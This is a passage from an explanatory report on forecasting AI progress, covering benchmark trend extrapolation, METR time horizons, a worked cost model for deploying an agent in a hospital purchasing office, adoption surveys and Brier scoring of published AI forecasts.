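| Straight line in log-odds | 31.2% | −10.1 |
| Constant doubling | 35.9% | −5.4 |
| Reported result (Claude Fable 5.2) | 41.3% | |

Constant doubling came closest, but this is weak evidence about the shape of the curve. Two points determine each curve exactly, so no data are left to check the fit. The first point is based on only six successes, and its 95% range is about 1.2% to 5.3%. Moving the first point across that range changes the constant-doubling prediction from 26% to 50%, and the log-odds prediction from 24% to 39%. The test conditions also changed between results, and the November figure is second-hand.

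An earlier hindcast would have done worse. Before July, the best published result was 4.17%, by Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February (Center for AI Safety). Assuming a constant doubling time, the rise from 2.5% in October to 4.17% in February predicts about 8% for July, half of what Fable 5 scored. Some of that error probably comes from the better harness and larger budget in July, which a curve fitted to earlier scores could not have included.

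The rate can't keep doubling every 3.4 months for much longer. Starting from 41.3%, it would reach about 83% in late February 2027 and pass 100% in the second half of March. The log-odds line, continued from the same 41.3% at its old slope, gives 65% in March and 91% in November 2027. The two curves are nearly the same at low rates, because R and R / (1 − R) are almost equal when R is small. A forecaster therefore can't tell them apart from early results and has to rely on the fact that the rate can't exceed 100%.

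The practical limit may also be well below 100%. A second freelancer of equal skill would not match the first every time, just as METR's maintainers rejected some of the human patches. Nobody has published the success rate another professional would get on the Remote Labor Index. Forecasters could use that rate as the level of human parity, though a better-than-human agent could exceed it.

### Saturation and replacement

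When the log-odds rise steadily, the percentage rises by about b × R × (1 − R) per month, where R is the current rate. With the hindcast's slope of b = 0.22, that is 0.5 points a month at a rate of 2.5%, 5.4 points at 41%, and 2 points at 90%. Someone following the percentage in the news would see a long period of little change, then a rapid rise, then a slowdown, even though the log-odds rose at a constant pace.

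Faulty tasks lower the highest score agents can reach, so progress appears to slow earlier. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose only six points before February 2026, from 74.9% to 80.9%, which looks like stagnation. The odds of success rose by about 40% if the maximum score is 100%, but more than tripled if it is about 84%, the ceiling that the faulty tasks imply. The exact ceiling is uncertain, and contamination may explain some of the rise, so the tripling is only an illustration. Still, a forecaster who extended the flat trend would have predicted a standstill that was largely caused by the test.

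Developers usually respond to saturation with a harder benchmark, on which scores start low again. Joining the old and new results into one line can create a false trend, even when both benchmarks use the same unit. METR's two task sets show how large the error can be. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 came out 109 days apart, and METR measured both models on each set.

| Task set | GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | Implied doubling time |
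|---|---|---|---|
| Old set for both | 138 minutes | 289 minutes | 102 days |
| New set for both | 214 minutes | 320 minutes | 188 days |
| Old set for GPT-5, new set for Opus 4.5 | 138 minutes | 320 minutes | 90 days |

Fitting a trend to results from both sets gives a doubling time less than half as long as fitting the new set alone. Forecasters can avoid this by running several older models on the new benchmark and fitting the trend only to results from the same version. METR did this in January, but running some of the oldest models would have required major changes to the harness, so its trend line since 2019 still uses old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

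METR changed its tasks again on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse at work that needs judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. To tell which of the three forecasts from Opus 4.5 came closest, a forecaster needs horizons for old and new models on the new tasks, because a change of tasks this large could shift the horizons by more than the trends differ.

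### Whether horizons are the right trend to follow

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Cotra considers METR's tasks some of the hardest and best in software, and human time the most useful way to make scores intuitive. Time horizons are useful for extrapolation because they cover models from 2019 onwards in one unit that a manager can understand and, unlike percentages, have no built-in maximum.

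Critics object to METR's tasks, its use of human time to measure difficulty and its 50% success threshold. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care that went into METR's problems but called the premise flawed, objecting to both the time measure and the threshold. Fithian's results partly answer the objection about time, because human time does track how hard METR's tasks are for models, except among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. The Remote Labor Index supports Marcus for work that mixes many trades. METR's 80% horizons have grown at a similar pace to its 50% horizons, as even the critic Nathan Witkin acknowledges.

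Witkin's *Against the METR graph* focuses on how unrealistic the tasks are, drawing on METR's own published list of differences from real work. A program scores every task, so the tasks leave little room for judgment. The model works without other agents, rarely has to ration a limited resource, and seldom faces consequences for a mistake. Witkin also objects that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample. Lee adds that real tasks depend on other tasks and other people, and that their goals may change along the way. These problems make the horizons too long as a guide to workplace performance, but they make the doubling time wrong only if the gap between test and workplace changes over time.

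Naam argues that the gap is growing. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published on their own research work, where agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from the capabilities index are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the difference comes from how the horizons are defined, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold correction would leave a factor of three or four.

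OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a separate check on the pace. It reports how often agents completed two groups of research tasks on their own. If we place each group at the geometric midpoint of its range of task lengths (2.8 and 5.7 hours), we can fit METR's logistic curve through both points to get a time horizon for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
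| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace, while the 80% horizon barely changed. So the supporters and Naam could both be describing the same data correctly. The 80% values are less reliable than the 50% values because they are far shorter than the shortest task in the fit. OpenAI's staff may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

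For software work at a 50% success rate, a doubling time of about four months is a reasonable central estimate, with a range from three months to six and a half. The estimates in this section, from 113 to 166 days, come from overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. At success rates of 80% or higher, the forecast should include the possibility of almost no growth for half a year. A firm should take the starting level from its own work, preferably from one kind of work at a time, because success rates can differ widely between kinds. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to serve finished models.

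## Building a deployment forecast and scoring it

A trend line predicts a pass rate for a future date. To forecast how much work an agent will finish, an office also has to account for acceptance rates, repeated attempts, checking time and cost. Each of these is uncertain, and the forecast depends on how the uncertainties combine.

### One office, six ranges

Suppose the purchasing office of a hospital group prepares 1,000 supplier comparisons a year (the numbers in this example are invented). For each one, an officer reads the quotes, checks them against the specification and writes a one-page recommendation. This takes her 90 minutes, which at $60 an hour costs $90. The office is considering having an agent write the recommendation. The officer would check it and, if she rejected it, send it back once with comments. If the second version also failed, she would do the comparison herself.

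The forecast needs six inputs:

- P is the agent's pass rate on an audited benchmark of office tasks.
- t is the fraction of that pass rate that remains when the agent gets this office's requests, which are vaguer than the benchmark's.
- c is the share of passing work that the officer accepts.
- r is the chance that the agent repairs a rejected recommendation after reading her comments. It will be low if the agent's failures cluster on the same kinds of quote.
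- k is the cost of one check, at $1 a minute.
- a is the cost of one attempt in tokens and software.

The officer accepts a share A = P × t × c of first versions. With H as the $90 cost of doing a comparison by hand, the agent finishes A + (1 − A) × r of the work, and the average cost of a comparison is

(a + k) × (2 − A) + (1 − A) × (1 − r) × H.

The factor 2 − A is the average number of attempts, since every comparison gets one and the rejected ones get another.

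With the middle value of each input, the officer accepts 30% of first versions, and repairs raise the finished share to 54%. Each comparison takes her about 67 minutes instead of 90 and costs $70 instead of $90. So an agent that passes 62% of a benchmark would cut her working time by 26%, or about 390 hours a year.

The table moves one input at a time from its worst value to its best and keeps the others in the middle.

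| Input | Worst | Middle | Best | Finished by the agent | Cost per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate (P) | 55% | 62% | 70% | 52% to 57% | $67 to $73 |
| Transfer to the office's requests (t) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 50% to 59% | $64 to $76 |
| Accepted share of passing work (c) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 48% to 61% | $63 to $78 |
| Repairs after comments (r) | 20% | 35% | 50% | 44% to 65% | $61 to $80 |
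| Minutes per check (k) | 25 | 15 | 10 | 54% | $62 to $87 |
| Cost per attempt (a) | $6 | $2 | $1 | 54% | $68 to $77 |

Checking time has the largest effect on cost, and the repair rate has the largest effect on how much work the agent finishes. The pass rate has the smallest effect on cost, partly because the benchmark has already narrowed its range. Even a new model with an 85% pass rate would save only about $8 more per comparison, roughly as much as the office would save by cutting the check from 15 minutes to 10.

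### Combining the ranges

A comparison would cost $120 if every input took its worst value and $36 if every input took its best. Both are very unlikely if the inputs vary independently. A simulation gives a more useful range. A short program draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the cost, repeats this 10,000 times and reports the 10th and 90th percentiles of the costs.

Another, rougher method that works by hand is to square the distance between the middle cost and the worst-case cost for each input, add up the squares and take the square root. The six distances are about $2.50, $5.60, $7.50, $9.50, $17 and $6.80, which combine to about $23. The same calculation on the favourable side gives $16. If each input has an 80% chance of falling within its range, the cost has roughly an 80% chance of falling between $54 and $93. The agent then has about a one in eight chance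 of costing more than having a person do the work.

The inputs probably don't vary independently. If the hospital's requests are unusually messy, the agent will fail more of them, its repairs will work less often and the checks will take longer. The true range is therefore wider than $54 to $93, but narrower than $36 to $120.

### Counting the same gap twice

Multiplying discounts makes the forecast too low when two of them measure the same failures. Suppose the officer tries the agent on 40 of the office's own requests and accepts 12 of its recommendations. That 30% acceptance rate already reflects vague requests, the agent's mistakes and her own strictness, so it replaces P × t × c. Multiplying it by the 0.8 discount for vague requests would give 24% and count their effect twice.

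The same problem arises with Remote Labor Index scores, which already measure acceptance, so a forecaster who starts from one should leave out c. If a benchmark already fails attempts for privacy mistakes, the forecast needs no further deduction for them.

A small trial also reduces the need for estimates. The 95% range for 12 successes out of 40 is about 18% to 45%. Combining the ranges for P, t and c gives nearly the same range, but with only 80% confidence. So the office learns slightly more from 40 comparisons than from the benchmark and both discounts together.

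### From capable agents to agents in use

The office's forecast assumes that the office will buy the agent. A forecast for all hospitals also has to predict when they will buy it and how widely they will use it.

Forecasters often predict when agents will pass a benchmark, then add a separate delay for each remaining obstacle. If they expect agents to pass in March 2027, they might add six months to connect the agents to purchasing software, four for security reviews and contracts, and eight for staff to change how they work, which gives September 2028. The AI Futures Project used a version of this method for *AI 2027*, starting from when agents would saturate a benchmark of AI research tasks.

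The method assumes that the forecaster has listed every delay and that the delays happen one after another. In practice, some delays overlap, which makes the forecast too late, and others are missing from the list, which makes it too early. Delays also tend to exceed their estimates by more than they fall short of them, so the median total delay is usually longer than the sum of the individual medians.

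The AI Futures Project has since used three other quantities, which it calls anchors, to link present evidence to a future milestone called the Automated Coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work.

| Anchor | What the forecaster extends | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The length of coding task that AI completes | Some known horizon marks the point where AI can replace engineers |
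| Coding uplift | How many times faster engineers work with AI | Estimates of the speed-up are accurate, or wrong by a steady factor |
| Revenue | Annual revenue of the leading AI company | Revenue keeps rising with capability, and some known revenue marks the milestone |

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave most weight to coding uplift, because the level that corresponds to an Automated Coder is easier to guess than the matching time horizon. Its simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant pace. If U₀ is the uplift now, U₁ the uplift at the milestone and D the doubling time, the wait is

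D × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put U₀ at 2, U₁ at 20 and D at five months. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. This gives a date of May 2028.

The forecast date depends much more on the present uplift than on the target. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the value in the group's full model, delays the date by less than four months. But METR's second developer trial suggested a present uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low, while an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4. The forecast date is May 2029 with a present uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

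The doubling time comes partly from the same surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The AI Futures Project correctly argues that exaggeration by staff wouldn't change the pace if it stayed constant. But the 1.25 was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey, so part of the rise may come from comparing different people and different kinds of average. The group allows for some of this by using a doubling time of five months, rather than the roughly three and a half months given by its own correction of the survey trend.

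For the revenue anchor, the AI Futures Project fits a curve relating the leading company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index and finds that revenue has multiplied by ten for every 15 points. The index rises by about 15 points a year, so the fit implies tenfold annual growth. The group lowers this to between five- and sevenfold because it expects a slowdown. Revenue helps with a deployment forecast because customers pay only after they have got past many of the obstacles that a benchmark leaves out, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company has to sell.

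Usage can also grow much faster than success. OpenAI reported that its median researcher's daily use of AI, valued at the prices outside customers pay, reached $2,400 in October 2026, up 62% in one month. Agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours had taken seven months to double. The increase in spending could come from more runs per researcher or more expensive runs, so it does not by itself show a sudden leap in capability.

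All three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder in August, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. But the same few people chose the values for each anchor, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They acknowledge they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Their dates also assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a forecast of what will happen must account for the chance of a deliberate slowdown.

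Instead of building a model, a forecaster can ask experts when they expect human-level AI. But an expert's answer combines a belief about how fast benchmark scores will rise with a belief about how well those scores measure progress towards human-level AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected AI to match humans broadly before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. It points out that someone could expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to come late, because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. Asking experts for both a score and a date can show which belief they disagree about.

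### How slowly use has grown

Adoption data count what firms have already done, so they include the effects of cost, mistrust and slow purchasing. The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, with the survey question unchanged, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in March 2031. If its log-odds rise at a constant rate instead, it will reach 50% at the end of 2029.

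Over a similar period, the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the Center for AI Safety described the score as doubling every three months and said that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. That claim is about what agents will be able to do, and the Census series shows little sign that firms are adopting AI anywhere near as fast. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, though, because a firm counts as a user whether one employee uses a chatbot or agents do a whole department's work. Deeper use among the 22% of firms that already use AI therefore wouldn't raise the figure.

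McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI, reported in *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Large firms are therefore expanding their use of agents faster than firms in general are starting to use AI, but the share of respondents reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

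Anthropic's economists Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory looked for the reasons in 66 interviews at 58 American firms, from dental practices to investment funds. All the firms were Anthropic's customers and the sample wasn't random, so the counts can't be generalized to the whole economy. According to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a report in Hungarian, automation ordered from the top often stalled because building a good system takes the knowledge of the people who do the job now, and they were reluctant to build their replacement. Some AI software that firms bought was outdated within months because newer models had overtaken it.

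Employers don't always benefit from the time saved either. One manager complained that staff used the ten hours a week AI saved them to walk their dogs. The firms that gained most had reorganised work around AI, for example by having developers also help design the product and talk to customers.

The interviews also suggest that forecasters should look for early effects in hiring and contractor spending rather than in dismissals. Only two of the firms had eliminated a job and dismissed someone because of automation, but two thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Nine had cut contractors, whose tasks someone had already described precisely enough to hand over.

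OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published on 10 November 2026, studies freelance work, which is close to the tasks in the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI did the study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, and both companies have a commercial interest in the result. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), a short news article, gives the main figures. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings than for others in the same month and category of work. The hourly rates offered differed by only 1.5%, but freelancers hired on AI-related hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

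These figures could mean that clients use AI to attempt bigger projects, or that AI-related projects have always been bigger. The study reports associations and doesn't claim to separate the two explanations. The data end in April 2026, before the models that scored above 10% on the Remote Labor Index. They also leave out the clearest cases of replacement, since a client who gives a job to an agent instead of a freelancer never posts it. Firms' financial accounts could show such replacement as less money going to freelancers and more to AI companies. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) takes this approach with spending data from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses.

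To forecast how many hospitals will use agents for purchasing in 2028, a forecaster should probably start from the adoption series and adjust it for a specific change, such as a purchasing system starting to include an agent by default. Discounting that figure again for unreliable agents or slow contracts would be another double count, because the adoption series already reflects both.

### Scoring the forecast

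Once the results are in, the Brier score measures how good a set of probabilities was. It is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave each statement and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement came true and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose the purchasing office runs the agent for a year, and it finishes 46% of the work at a cost of $78 per comparison. The first forecaster took her probabilities from the ranges above. A colleague was very sure that an agent with a 62% pass rate would finish 62% of the work at about $51 per comparison.

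| Statement | Outcome | Forecaster | Squared error | Colleague | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost below $90 | True | 87% | 0.017 | 99% | 0.000 |
| Cost below $70 | False | 50% | 0.250 | 95% | 0.903 |
| Agent finishes at least 40% | True | 90% | 0.010 | 99% | 0.000 |
| Agent finishes at least half | False | 65% | 0.423 | 95% | 0.903 |
| Average | | | 0.175 | | 0.451 |

Both expected the agent to finish at least half the work, and both were wrong, but the colleague was more confident, so his penalty on that statement was more than twice hers. He scored slightly better than she did on the two statements that came true.

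The score rewards honesty. If a statement has a true chance q and the forecaster says p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second part doesn't depend on her forecast, so she does best by reporting the chance she believes, which makes the first part zero. The second part is also why scores on hard and easy questions aren't comparable, since someone who forecasts near-certainties gets a low score without much skill. A score should therefore be reported next to that of a simple baseline on the same questions, such as "no change" or last year's trend.

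Four forecasts about one office are weak evidence of forecasting skill, especially since one unexpected result can decide several of them. The office could make a separate forecast for each month and each kind of request, then check whether about 80% of the results fell inside its 80% ranges. If only half did, the ranges are too narrow, even if the middle values were right on average.

### How published forecasts did

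Many public predictions about AI come without a probability, which makes them hard to score. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false, and adds that AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to evaluate. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, in 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

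Both forecasts were too optimistic about AI. Epoch AI's review of predictions for 2025 also discusses forecasters who overshot, though Epoch AI doesn't think forecasters as a group should change their views much as a result. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark performance suggests the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, and its panels predicted results such as scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, and METR's 80% time horizon.

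The self-grading of *AI 2027* shows errors in both directions within a single forecast. The scenario, published in April 2025, included dated numbers so that people could check it later. The grading measures the pace of progress by comparing how far a quantity has moved with how far the scenario predicted it would move by then. If a change expected to take 12 months took 16, progress ran at 75% of the predicted pace.

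AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated overall progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. The August grading gave 70% to 90%. Some of that difference may come from the method, because the August grading no longer included older predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025.

The average also hides errors in opposite directions. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, as the graders pointed out in a reply on Second Thoughts. Their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025 was too high, which the AI Futures Project attributes to not yet having the results of METR's first developer trial. Public awareness of AI was the biggest error in the August grading, though the graders suspect their survey measures it badly. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into one national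 effort by mid-2026, which hadn't happened, but the predicted six-month lag of Chinese models was close to the measured seven.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had forecast. Their most aggressive forecast from August had given progress that fast by November a chance of less than 4%. If METR is right, that forecast's Brier score is at least 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1.

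It is still uncertain whether METR is right. At the low end of its range, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI, the speed-up would be only 1.24. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, so we can only score the forecast against another estimate. Naam draws the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's data, in which the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* implied. The two conclusions can both be true if Anthropic's research sped up while the most dependable agents improved only slowly, or if the two companies differ.

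According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team also hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. If METR's figure holds up, Anthropic estimated its own acceleration better than most outside forecasters did, despite its interest in the answer.

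Forecasters' medians have shifted a lot in response to such news. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland wrote that his older median of 2030 for a similar milestone looked more accurate than his model's December 2028. In November, he and his colleagues all expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers, a harder milestone, to arrive in 2027.

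Forecasters should revise their median in response to evidence, but a series of revisions in the same direction suggests that they could have moved further the first time. In late July 2026, the median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032, and that forecast can't be scored until the question resolves.

The 2027 forecasts can be scored much sooner. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the November update but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If one forecaster said 45% and another 60%, their Brier scores would be 0.30 and 0.16 if it arrived, and 0.20 and 0.36 if it didn't. A difference that small on one event is weak evidence of which forecaster is better, so anyone choosing whom to rely on would also need their records on many smaller questions.
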